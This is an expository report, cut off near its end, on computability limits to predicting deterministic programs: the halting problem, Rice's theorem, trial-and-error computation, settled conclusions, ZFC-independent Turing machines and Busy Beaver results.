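# Can a deterministic general-purpose program's conclusions be known without running it?

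## What is being asked, and five senses of "predictable"

In a deterministic program, each state of the computation fixes the next one, so the code and starting data determine everything the program will ever print. It does not follow that anyone can say in advance what it will print. The author of a five-line program may have no idea how it will end and no better way to find out than to run it and wait, and for some programs even waiting never gives an answer.

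Mathematicians have studied this gap since the 1930s. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, treat it as common knowledge that a deterministic system can be unpredictable, and note that the reasons vary from case to case. Some physical systems are hard to predict because tiny errors in measuring their present state grow into large errors in the forecast. A program's starting data can be copied exactly, but its result may still be unpredictable, either because no general method gives the answer or because every method takes about as long as the program itself. People use the word "unpredictable" for both the measurement problem and the computational one.

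### Laplace's intellect and Lovelace's engine

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known description of determinism in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one moment, and is vast enough to analyse these data. Such an intellect would know the future with the same certainty as the past. Laplace's intellect needs both complete data and the power to work out what follows from them. Complete data are out of reach in physics, but we can have them for a program, because its code and starting data fit on a disk. The whole difficulty with a program is therefore in working out what follows.

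In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing compared predicting a digital computer with Laplace's idea of predicting the universe, and concluded that predicting the computer is nearer to practicability. In the universe, he argued, the displacement of one electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, whereas a digital computer jumps between definite states and small disturbances do not build up. This is true of voltages, which the hardware keeps pulling back to a definite 0 or 1, but it would not hold for data, since changing a single stored digit can produce a run that soon has nothing in common with the original. Turing's method of prediction is to give the machine's table of rules to another computer and let that computer work through it, which amounts to running the program on a different machine.

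A person can know exactly how to order a machine to do something without knowing what the result will be. Ada Lovelace seems to rule this out in an 1842 remark about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Turing discusses a variant of this remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He first replies that machines often surprise him, largely because he calculates hurriedly. This is a weak argument, since a more careful person might have calculated properly. His second reply is better. He says that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. This assumption is often useful, but it is false.

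### Programs, states and runs

The *state* of a program is everything that affects what it does next, namely the contents of its memory and the place it has reached in its instructions. A *step* takes it from one state to the next. The *initial state* is the code and all the data present before the first step, and the *run* is the sequence of states that follows. If the program later receives signals from outside, the initial data has to include them, because otherwise the initial state doesn't determine the run.

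Theorists usually work with an idealised device, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table that specifies, for each symbol and internal state, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The computation ends if the machine reaches a special halting state, which may never happen. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, this simple device can compute whatever any reasonable kind of computer can.

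A *general-purpose* or *universal* program can carry out any computation when given a description of it as input. In Zwirn and Delahaye's notation, a universal machine U satisfies U(i, m) = T(m), where T is the i-th machine on a numbered list of all machines and m is T's input. Any question about what a program will do is therefore also a question about what the universal program will do when given that program's description. Predicting the universal program in all cases thus requires predicting every program.

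In this report, a *conclusion* is a statement that the program outputs at a definite step. It need not be true. Turing distinguishes errors of functioning, where the hardware does something its design rules out, from errors of conclusion, where the machine works correctly but types a false statement. His example of the second is a machine that types "0 = 1" repeatedly, so its output is easy to predict even though it is always false.

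### The Goldbach program

In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed that every even number is the sum of two primes, which are numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves. Science News' *Prime conjecture verified to new heights* gives the example 8 = 3 + 5. The modern version starts at 4. The following program searches for an exception.

```
1. Let n be 4.
2. Let p be 2.
3. If p and n − p are both prime, add 2 to n and go back to line 2.
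4. If p is less than n/2, add 1 to p and go back to line 3.
5. Print n and stop.
```

The program tries every way of splitting n into two parts. When it finds two primes it moves on to the next even number, and it prints only if every split has failed. Its state consists of n, p and the number of the next line. Treating the test for primes as a single operation, the run begins like this:

| Step | Line | What happens | n | p |
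|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n becomes 4 | 4 | – |
| 2 | 2 | p becomes 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 2 are prime, so n goes up | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | p becomes 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 is not prime | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 is less than 3, so p goes up | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 and 3 are prime, so n goes up | 8 | 3 |

Step 11 finishes checking 8, and the run continues with 10 = 3 + 7 and 12 = 5 + 7. It is known to continue far beyond that. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi report on the project page *Goldbach conjecture verification* that by April 2012 their software had tested every even number up to 4·10^18 and found no exception. The work took about 782 years of processor time, spread over many computers. They double-checked the results only up to 4·10^17, so for the other nine tenths of the range we rely on a single pass having had no undetected hardware faults. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *GoldbachGPU*,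 offers open-source software for continuing the search on graphics processors.

The Goldbach conjecture still seems to be unproved. *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*, a web page that despite its title tests the claim only up to a million, reviewed the literature in March 2026 and found several announced proofs that mainstream mathematicians had not accepted. It is a modest source, but it agrees with the rest of the record. So nobody knows whether this program will ever print anything, even though a child could follow its steps with pencil and paper.

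### Five senses

Is the Goldbach program predictable? It depends on which of five things one means.

In the weakest sense its future is *fixed*. Either it prints a number at some definite step or it never prints, and what anyone believes or calculates makes no difference to which. This much is true of every deterministic program, and it tells us nothing about what we can find out. Nor does knowledge require it. Suppose a program throws a real die a hundred times, ignores the results and prints "done". Its initial state does not fix the throws, and yet we know what it will conclude. (Watching a machine does not normally reveal which sort it is, as Turing noted, since a program that reads off the digits of π can look just like one that throws dice.)

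A second sense is *decidable*, which applies to whole classes of yes-or-no questions. A class is decidable if one procedure answers every question in it correctly and in finite time. For example, the questions "Has the Goldbach program printed anything by step n?", one for each n, form a decidable class, because one can carry out n steps and look. The single question "Will the Goldbach program ever print?" is also decidable, because either a procedure that just answers "yes" or one that just answers "no" is correct, even though we do not know which. The term is informative only for large classes, such as the question whether program P ever stops, asked of every P. That is the halting problem, the standard source of undecidable questions.

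Another sense of "predictable" is *provable*. A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted at the outset, and rules for deriving further statements. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Checking a formal proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great open problems of mathematics, which he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, and no human could check it. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the Lean checker and declared "full confidence" the next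 day.

A proof can show that a program will never print, even when no amount of running could show it. If we changed the Goldbach program to search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers, it would never print, because two even numbers always add up to an even number. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would likewise show that the original program never prints, but nobody has found one.

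The fourth sense concerns speed. A program has a *shortcut* if one can find its state at step n with much less computation than running the n steps takes. If a program only adds 1 to a counter, its state after 10^30 steps is obvious, though no computer could run it that far. The Goldbach program is a less clear case. Instead of the five lines above, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used software that generates primes in bulk. Near 10^18, one processor core covered 10^12 consecutive integers in about 48 minutes, or some 170 million even numbers a second. This is far faster than trying each split afresh, but the software still checks the even numbers one after another, and going twice as far takes slightly more than twice the time.

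Decidability does not guarantee a shortcut, because "in finite time" allows any finite time. Asking for a shortcut to a single result also raises the same kind of problem as the lone question. Zwirn and Delahaye observe that for any single result somebody already has, the fastest program is one that prints it. So asking for a shortcut makes sense only when one method must give the states at all n.

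Finally, a result may be *estimable*, which means that one can give it a well-founded probability without having computed or proved it. Large numbers near n are prime about once in every log n cases, where log is the natural logarithm. If primes were scattered at random with that frequency, a large even number would have a huge number of splits into two primes. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood refined this idea in 1922. They conjectured that the number of ways, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately, approaches

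2C · n / (log n · (log n − 2)) · (a product that is never less than 1),

where C is about 0.66 and the product depends on the odd primes that divide n. Near 4·10^18 this comes to at least 3·10^15 ways, and an exception to Goldbach's conjecture would need to have none.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call the numerical evidence for the formula very strong. Up to 10^10, a version adjusted by Richard Crandall and Carl Pomerance is never off by more than 40,150, and that error occurs where the predicted count is about 27 million. So we have good reason to be highly confident that the Goldbach program will never print. But the formula is itself a conjecture, and it describes how the count behaves as n grows without limit, so it does not rule out a single exception. By contrast, the digit of π in the 10^100th decimal place is fixed, and a known procedure would produce it in finite time, but no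 computer will get that far by any known method. The sensible estimate is that each of the ten possible digits has a one in ten chance of being correct.

### Three targets

We also have to say what we want to predict. One target is the program's state at a given step. We can always find that state by running the program, if we have enough time and memory, so the only interesting question is whether any other method is faster.

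Another target is whether the program will *ever* output a given statement. Running the program is guaranteed to settle this only if the answer is yes. If the Goldbach program is ever going to print a number, someone who waits long enough will see it, but no amount of waiting can show that it will never print one. All even numbers up to 4·10^18 have been checked so far, and infinitely many remain.

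The third target is the program's *settled conclusion*, the one it finally keeps. This is usually what we want from a program that reasons, since such a program may output one answer and later replace it. Suppose we alter the Goldbach program so that it counts all the ways to split each even number into two primes and reports the latest number that has exactly one. It reports 4, 6, 8 and then 12, skipping 10 because 10 is both 3 + 7 and 5 + 5. Since the number of splits grows so fast, 12 looks settled, but running the program cannot show that it is, however long we wait. If a later number did replace 12, we would learn that 12 had not been settled, but we still wouldn't know whether the new number was.

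A program may also have no settled conclusion. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers in order, splits each into two primes using the smallest prime possible, and prints that prime whenever it is larger than all those before it. In the range that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues covered, its last two outputs would be 9629 and then 9781, the latter for the number 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. We can know without running the program that it will eventually replace 9781, and every later answer, unless it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and stops. This is because there are arbitrarily long runs of consecutive numbers that contain no primes. An even number just above such a run cannot be the sum of a small prime and another prime, because the other prime would have to lie in the run.

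## What the halting problem shows about a program's eventual conclusions

It is often easy to see whether a program stops. A program whose only instruction is "print 'done' and stop" stops, and one whose only instruction is "go back to line 1" runs forever. Solving the halting problem would require a single procedure that takes any program with any input and correctly reports, in finite time, whether the program stops on that input. A proof only a few lines long shows that no such procedure exists.

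### The diagonal argument

A program's code is text, so it can be the input to another program or to the program itself. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. Suppose a procedure HALTS(p, x) always finishes, and returns "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if p runs forever. Anyone could then write the following program, Q, which takes the text of a program p as input.

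```
Q(p):
1. Compute HALTS(p, p).
2. If the result is "yes", loop for ever.
3. If the result is "no", stop.
```

Line 1 uses HALTS to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input, which takes finite time because HALTS always finishes. Lines 2 and 3 then make Q do the opposite, so Q stops on p exactly when p does not stop on p.

When Q runs on its own text, line 1 computes HALTS(Q, Q). If the result is "yes", meaning that Q will stop, line 2 sends Q into an endless loop. If the result is "no", meaning that Q will run forever, line 3 stops it. Either way, HALTS is wrong about Q, which contradicts our assumption that it is never wrong. The rest of Q is only a loop and a stop, which any program can contain, so HALTS cannot exist.

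The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table that lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell records whether the program stops on that input, and the cells on the diagonal record whether each program stops on its own text. Q does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so its row would have to differ from every row in the table, including its own.

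Some checkers never give a wrong answer but sometimes run for ever without giving any. If we build Q from one of these and apply the checker to Q running on Q, both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so it never answers, and Q stays stuck on line 1. Anyone who is sure that the checker makes no mistakes can therefore work out that Q running on Q never stops, although the checker cannot. We could add this case to the checker by hand, but we could then build a new Q that the improved checker cannot decide.

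Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers* does not contain this argument, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, although textbooks usually credit the paper with it. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of infinitely long numbers. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential proof in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book. Turing did prove that it is undecidable whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is the more useful result for anyone interested in a program's conclusions.

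### From stopping to output

The question "Will this program ever output X?" is Turing's printing problem with a statement in place of a symbol. It is exactly as hard as the halting problem, because we can translate each problem into the other.

Deciding whether a program P ever outputs X is no harder than deciding whether a program halts. Suppose we had a procedure that decides halting. We could write a second program that runs P, stops as soon as P prints X, and loops forever if P stops without printing X. This second program halts if and only if P outputs X, so applying the halting procedure to it would tell us whether P ever outputs X.

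Deciding whether a program ever outputs a given statement is no easier than deciding whether it stops. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program and any statement, whether the program ever outputs the statement. To find out whether a program P stops, we pick a statement X that P has no instruction to print, and alter P so that it prints X just before stopping. We then apply the procedure to the altered program and X, without running the program. The answer is "yes" exactly when P stops. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

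Only the second translation proves that output is undecidable. A halting procedure would also help answer many easy questions, so the first translation alone doesn't show that the output question is hard. To show that a question is hard, one has to show that answering it would also answer a question already known to be hard. Mathematicians call this a *reduction*.

### What waiting can show

As with the Goldbach program, running a program for long enough will show that it outputs X if it does, but may never show that it doesn't. A class of yes-or-no questions is *semi-decidable* when some procedure eventually confirms every "yes", whether or not it can also confirm every "no".

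However many ways people devise to prove that a program will never output X, any fixed procedure that gives no wrong answers will miss some programs that never do. If a procedure missed none, we could run it alongside any program, one step of each in turn. In finite time, either the program would output X or the procedure would confirm that it never will. We could then decide for every program whether it outputs X, but that problem is undecidable.

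We also cannot calculate how long to wait for a program to output X. Suppose a rule could compute, from any program's text, a number of steps after which X will never appear if it has not appeared already. We could then run the program for that many steps and decide whether it ever outputs X, but that question is undecidable. Any computable rule therefore gives too few steps for some program that does eventually output X.

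Some endless runs are easy to recognise. If a program returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever, because each state determines the next. We can detect this by recording every state and looking for a repeat. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty of the halting problem therefore lies entirely in runs that neither stop nor repeat a state. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the Goldbach program runs this way, because n keeps growing and so no state recurs.

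### Rice's theorem

The same limit applies to questions other than whether X is among a program's outputs. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and decide, correctly and in finite time in every case, whether its set of outputs has a given property, unless every program's set of outputs has the property or none does. This result is known as Rice's theorem. The paper is about programs that list numbers, but the theorem also applies to programs that output statements, because we can number all possible statements. Modern textbooks usually state the theorem for the function that a program computes from inputs to outputs.

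A common proof goes by way of halting. Take the property of never outputting a false statement, and suppose that we could decide it. Given any program A and input x, we write this program:

```
1. Run A on x without printing anything.
2. Print "0 = 1".
```

If A stops on x, the new program prints a falsehood. If A runs forever, the new program never reaches line 2 and prints nothing, so it is truthful. Deciding whether the new program is truthful would therefore decide whether A stops on x. For another property, we first ask whether a program that prints nothing has it. Then we replace line 2 with a program for which the answer is the opposite. Such a program exists because some programs have the property and others lack it. The same proof works for properties that depend on the order of the outputs, which Rice's sets do not record.

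Rice also asked which properties of a program's output one can at least confirm. One can confirm that the outputs include k, but not that there are no outputs or that the outputs are exactly a given set. A program that has printed only 5 for a year might still print 6. Rice conjectured that a property can be confirmed only if some finite part of the output is always enough to establish it, and this turned out to be correct.

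The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "print" or runs to more than a thousand lines. We can decide these by reading the code. The theorem also does not apply to what a program does within a fixed number of steps. We can decide whether a program outputs X in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Whether it does so is not a property of its outputs alone, because a program that wastes a million steps before starting work can have the same outputs as one that starts immediately.

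The theorem does not show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Rice added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code* overlooks this, as one reply points out with the example of a program that consists only of "return 0", which provably halts.

### One run and many questions

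Any yes-or-no question about one program with a fixed input is trivially decidable, as the question about the Goldbach program was. The same holds for any finite set of such questions. A thousand of them have 2^1000 possible lists of answers, one of those lists is correct, and a program that looks up its answers in that list will never make a mistake, though we may not know which list it is. The halting theorem applies only when one finite procedure must handle infinitely many cases, so it does not concern our ignorance of which list is correct.

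A single program, however, can supply infinitely many cases of the halting problem, one for each input. Davis stated his version for one fixed machine with varying starting data. Hamkins and Nenu point out that this version is just as general if the machine is universal, because it can then imitate every other program. Even if we know every line of a general-purpose program and understand what each line does, no procedure gives its eventual conclusion for every input.

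An open-ended reasoner is a program that accepts questions of any kind and works on them without a fixed time limit. If it can carry out any computation that a question describes, it is a universal program, and no procedure predicts its conclusions on all questions. But the theorem does not rule out predicting its conclusion on one question from one initial state.

What if the reasoner receives no questions and works through problems of its own? There is then only one run to predict, but this may not help. Suppose we number all the programs that need no input, and run the following:

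```
1. Let n be 1.
2. Run each of programs 1 to n from its beginning for n steps.
3. Print the number of each one that stopped.
4. Add 1 to n and go back to line 2.
```

This program has no input and just one initial state. If program k ever stops, the number k will sooner or later appear in the output, and if program k never stops, k will never appear. For each k, the question whether k will appear has a fixed answer. But no procedure gives the right answer for every k, since it would solve the halting problem. (We can write any input into a program's code, so leaving inputs out does not make the problem easier.)

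A reasoner that keeps taking up new problems is more like this program than like the Goldbach program, which can print only one thing. There may be no method that predicts, for every statement, whether the reasoner will ever output it, although any one statement might be easy to predict. Separately, for some k, we cannot prove the answer from given axioms.

### Programs that revise their answers

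Seeing X appear tells us little if the program can withdraw it later. Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied such programs. Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965) considers procedures that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such a procedure solves a problem *in the limit* if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) lets a machine print "yes" and "no" any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is always right. It drops the requirement that anyone be able to tell which answer is the last.

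In this sense a very simple program solves the halting problem. It runs some other program and comments on it:

```
1. Run the other program for one more step, unless it has stopped.
2. If it has stopped, print "halts". Otherwise print "never halts".
3. Go back to line 1.
```

If the other program stops at step 1,000, the output is "never halts" 999 times and "halts" from then on. If it never stops, the output is always "never halts". In both cases, the answers are correct from some point on and change at most once.

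This does not contradict the halting theorem, which is about procedures that finish with an answer we can rely on. When the program above prints "halts", that answer is final, but "never halts" means only that the other program has not stopped yet. If the other program does run for ever, the first answer is correct and never changes, but we cannot confirm this from the output, however long we watch.

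The number of revisions also matters. Suppose a program reports how many of the first hundred programs on our list have stopped so far. Its answer can only go up, at most a hundred times. Someone who learned the final number could use it to answer all hundred halting questions, by running the programs until that many had stopped and concluding that the rest never would. Putnam showed that the classes of questions a program can solve with some fixed maximum number of revisions are exactly those that can be built from semi-decidable classes using "and", "or" and "not".

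A program can solve more problems if the number of revisions is finite in each case but has no fixed maximum. Putnam showed that the classes solvable in the limit are those that an ordinary program could decide if it had correct answers to all halting questions. Taking limits of limits extends this further. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur showed in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (1975) that finitely many nested limits are enough to obtain any function definable in the language of arithmetic.

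### Settled conclusions

We can now say precisely what it is for a program to have a settled conclusion. Write a(t) for the answer it displays at step t. The program settles on X if

there is a step s such that, at every step t from s onwards, a(t) = X.

The definition first requires that some step exist and then makes a claim about all the steps after it. "The program outputs X" requires only that some step exist. The difference determines what we can learn by running a program that does not stop:

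| Question | Logical form | What the run can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Does it output X within n steps? | a check of n steps | yes or no |
| Does it ever output X? | there is a step | only yes |
| Does it never output X? | at every step | only no |
| Does it settle on X? | there is a step after which, at every later step | neither |

A program that has displayed X for a billion steps may withdraw it at the next step, and one that has just withdrawn X may return to it and keep it for good.

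Whether a program settles on X is strictly harder to decide than whether it halts. The argument uses a distinction from *On Computable Numbers*, where Turing called a machine "circular" if it never writes more than a finite number of digits, and "circle-free" otherwise. For any program P that prints digits, we can write a program R that displays X but switches to "not X" for one step each time P prints a digit. R settles on X exactly when P prints only finitely many digits. A procedure that decided what programs settle on would therefore decide which programs are circle-free.

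Hamkins and Nenu give an example of P that searches for twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit whenever it finds a new pair. Whether there are infinitely many pairs was an open question when they wrote. If there are, R goes back and forth for ever. If there are finitely many, R settles on X at the last pair, while P goes on searching for ever. In either case, someone watching R would see X displayed for longer and longer stretches.

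This problem is harder than the halting problem. Suppose we had an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every halting question. Whenever R displays X, we could ask the oracle about a program that continues R from that point and stops at the next change. If that program never stops, R has settled. If it does stop, we wait for the change and ask again. We eventually find out if R settles, but if it never does, we go on asking forever. This method therefore confirms only the "yes" cases, just as waiting does when the question is whether a program outputs X. No other use of the oracle would decide every case either. As Hamkins and Nenu note, deciding which programs are circle-free is as hard as solving the halting problem for programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and the diagonal argument applies to those programs as well.

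If we had a guarantee that the program settles on a conclusion, we could find that conclusion by asking the oracle finitely many questions. Without an oracle, the guarantee is not enough. The program that prints "never halts" until the other program stops is certain to settle, because it revises its answer at most once, but no procedure gives its final answer in every case.

If a reasoner signals when an answer is final, for instance by stopping, anyone who waits for the signal will know its settled conclusion. But a program that always signals a final answer, and is always right, is an ordinary decision procedure, so it cannot answer every halting question. A reasoner that takes on all such questions must get some wrong, leave some unanswered, or give answers it may later withdraw.

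*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth a dollar if the statement is true, and requires that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices. The price of every statement must therefore converge, because if one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at the bottom and selling at the top.

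A price can converge without ever settling, because it can keep moving by smaller and smaller amounts. The theorem gives no date by which the price will stay within a cent of its limit. If the limit is exactly 50 cents, the price may cross 50 cents infinitely often. The reasoner would then never settle on whether the statement is more likely true than false, even though its probability converges.

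## What can be proven about a single run from its initial state

If a program outputs something, however late in its run, that fact can be proven from its initial state. For example, if a program prints X at its billionth step, there is a proof that it prints X, using only the code, the data and some very elementary arithmetic. The halting problem does not rule out such proofs, but a true statement that the program will never output something may have no proof.

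### The record of a run is a proof

We get the proof by writing down the run. The table of the Goldbach program's first seven steps is close to a formal proof that n is 8 after step 7. The formal version has a statement for each step, such as "after step 5, n is 6, p is 2 and the next line is 4". Each statement follows from the one before it by one of the program's rules and a small calculation. In this example, the calculation is that 6 − 2 = 4 and that 4 is not prime.

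The calculations need axioms too, but weak ones are enough. Robinson arithmetic, which Raphael Robinson introduced in 1950, has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. If x′ is the number after x, two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. They give a proof that 2 + 2 = 4:

2 + 2 = 2 + 1′ = (2 + 1)′ = (2 + 0′)′ = (2 + 0)′′ = 2′′ = 4.

If a program outputs X from a given initial state, Robinson arithmetic can prove that it does. This theory is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x for all numbers, but it proves every true statement of the form "there is a number such that ...", if a finite calculation can check the rest of the statement for any given number. "This program outputs X" has that form because we can encode the record of a finite run as a number. It means that some number encodes a correct record that starts from this initial state and ends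 with the output X.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) relies on a closely related fact about Peano arithmetic, a stronger system that also allows proof by induction. For any computable function and any input, Peano arithmetic proves what the function's value is and that this value is unique. So if a program stops, every question about its output has a provable answer. If a program runs forever, every question about its first n steps has a provable answer, including questions about what it does not print in that time.

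### A machine that looks for a contradiction

No procedure that avoids wrong answers can recognise every program that never outputs X. Searching all the proofs in a formal system one by one avoids wrong answers if the system proves no falsehoods about programs. Therefore, for every such system, there is some program that never outputs X, but the system cannot prove that it never does.

One explicit example is a program that lists everything provable in ZFC and stops if it ever reaches 0 = 1. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the system on which mathematicians base most of their work. The program runs for ever exactly if ZFC is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the program runs for ever. If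 ZFC is inconsistent, the program stops, and the record of its run proves that it stops.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a Turing machine for which ZFC has this problem. It has 7,910 internal states, which are the rows of its table of rules, not the successive states of its run. They wrote the program in a language of their own. Translating each command into a separate group of internal states would have taken 340,943 states. They avoided most of these by having the machine write the program on its tape and interpret it there.

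Their machine tests a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, rather than looking for a contradiction in ZFC directly. The graphs' nodes are finite sets of fractions, and their edges depend only on the relative order of those fractions. According to Friedman, the statement is equivalent to the consistency of a system somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a proof that the machine never halts would show that ZFC is consistent. But BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by people who look for such machines, notes that Friedman has not published a proof of the equivalence.

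Later machines avoid that gap. Ligocki and House, who both work on small Turing machines, explain in letters about these results that the later machines look for a contradiction in ZFC without two of its axioms, choice and regularity. (Regularity rules out, for example, a set that is a member of itself.) House says the smaller system is consistent if and only if ZFC is, because there is a mechanical way to turn any proof of a contradiction in ZFC into one in the smaller system.

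The smallest machine had 748 internal states by the end of May 2016 and 432 by August 2025. Ligocki warned that the machines down to 432 might contain minor bugs, because he knew of nobody who had formally verified them. According to BusyBeaverWiki, contributors then set four records between 11 and 21 October 2026, some with help from ChatGPT in the search. The current record is Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine, which has 215 internal states and only 430 rules, one for each pair of internal state and symbol. The last three machines come with proofs that the contributors wrote with AI assistance in Rocq, a program for checking formal proofs.

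A machine's behaviour is unprovable only relative to a particular formal system. Any single run can be settled in some trustworthy system, though no one such system settles every run. For example, if we add to ZFC the axiom that ZFC is consistent, the new system proves in a few lines that the 215-state machine never halts, and most people who trust ZFC would trust the new axiom too. But the new system cannot prove its own consistency either, so there is another machine whose behaviour it cannot settle.

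The same example applies to settled conclusions. The program described earlier displays "never halts" until the program it watches stops. If it watches the 215-state machine and ZFC is consistent, it will display "never halts" forever, but ZFC cannot prove that this answer is settled.

A question is *independent* of ZFC only if ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, so we also need to know that ZFC does not prove that the machine halts. Consistency does not guarantee this. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) explains that a consistent theory can have "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and may prove that a machine halts after a nonstandard number of steps, which corresponds to no real run. To rule this out for ZFC, we have to assume that ZFC is right about which machines halt.

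Proofs that a machine *never* halts are safer in this respect. If a consistent system at least as strong as Robinson arithmetic proves that a machine never halts, then the machine never halts. If the machine did halt, the record of its run would give a proof in the same system that it halts, and the system would be inconsistent.

### The five-state machines

People have settled every case for machines with five internal states. ZFC becomes unable to settle every case somewhere between the smallest machines and the 215-state one.

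In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the greatest number of steps that a machine with n internal states and two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. This number is called BB(n), after the Busy Beaver game, Radó's name for the problem. If such a machine is still running after BB(n) steps, it will never halt, but no program can compute BB(n) for every n. ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(215), because it could then also prove that the 215-state machine never halts. A proof of the value of BB(25) would settle Goldbach's conjecture in principle, because a machine with 25 internal states can carry out the Goldbach search.

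In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A computer can confirm this almost at once. Proving that no five-state machine halts after more steps is much harder. Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which hundreds of volunteers helped to develop online. An anonymous contributor known as mxdys completed it in 2024 in Coq, now called Rocq.

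There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the table of a five-state machine. Many differ only in the names of the states or in rules the machine never uses, and removing such duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof covers each one. If a machine halts, a computer runs it until it does. For the others, the usual method is to find a set of situations (tape contents, head position and internal state) that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts inside such a set can never halt. The method is practical because the set can be much larger than the set of situations the machine visits, and a larger set is often easier to describe.

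All the general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and then repeats a pattern of 8,468,569,863 steps forever, moving along the tape with each repetition. At a trillion steps per second, it would take more than 10^32 years to reach the repeating part. Contributors discovered the pattern using software that skips over long predictable stretches, then proved in Coq that the pattern continues forever. The whole Coq proof takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores.

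Some six-state machines halt but run too long for anyone to watch. The current record holder stops after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers 2^2^2^... in which the number of 2s is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Even the much smaller record of 2022 has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, according to Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025). In a comment on Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates*, Ligocki says he needed some number theory to analyse that machine's run because no simulator could finish it. So a step-by-step record of a halting run always proves that the machine halts, but it can be too long for anyone to write down.

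The six-state case is still open. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 608 machines remained undecided as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Whether some of them halt, including one called Antihydra, depends on number theory problems that look very hard. Blanchard and colleagues, echoing Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

### Proofs shorter than the run

If the only proof of a program's conclusion is the record of its run, we have gained nothing by asking for a proof. Whether we can know the conclusion *without running the program* depends on whether there is a much shorter proof, and whether we can find it. Here is a program that has one:

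```
1. Let n be 6.
2. Replace n by n × n. Do this 10^100 times.
3. Print the last digit of n and stop.
```

No computer could finish this loop, or even store n after a few hundred squarings, but we can still prove what the program prints. At the start, n ends in 6. If n ends in 6, then n × n also ends in 6, because 6 × 6 = 36. By induction, n ends in 6 after every squaring, so the program prints 6.

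Could every long run have a proof as short as this? There is a general limit. Suppose that a formal system uses c different symbols. There are about c^L texts of up to L symbols, and checking whether one of them is a correct proof takes little time compared with c^L. We can therefore search all proofs of up to L symbols in roughly c^L steps. If every run of t steps had a proof of its result within that length, this search would find the result of any of them. But by the time hierarchy theorem, there are problems that a program can solve in t steps and that no program can solve in much fewer. So c^L cannot be much smaller than t, which means that L must be at least about

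log t / log c.

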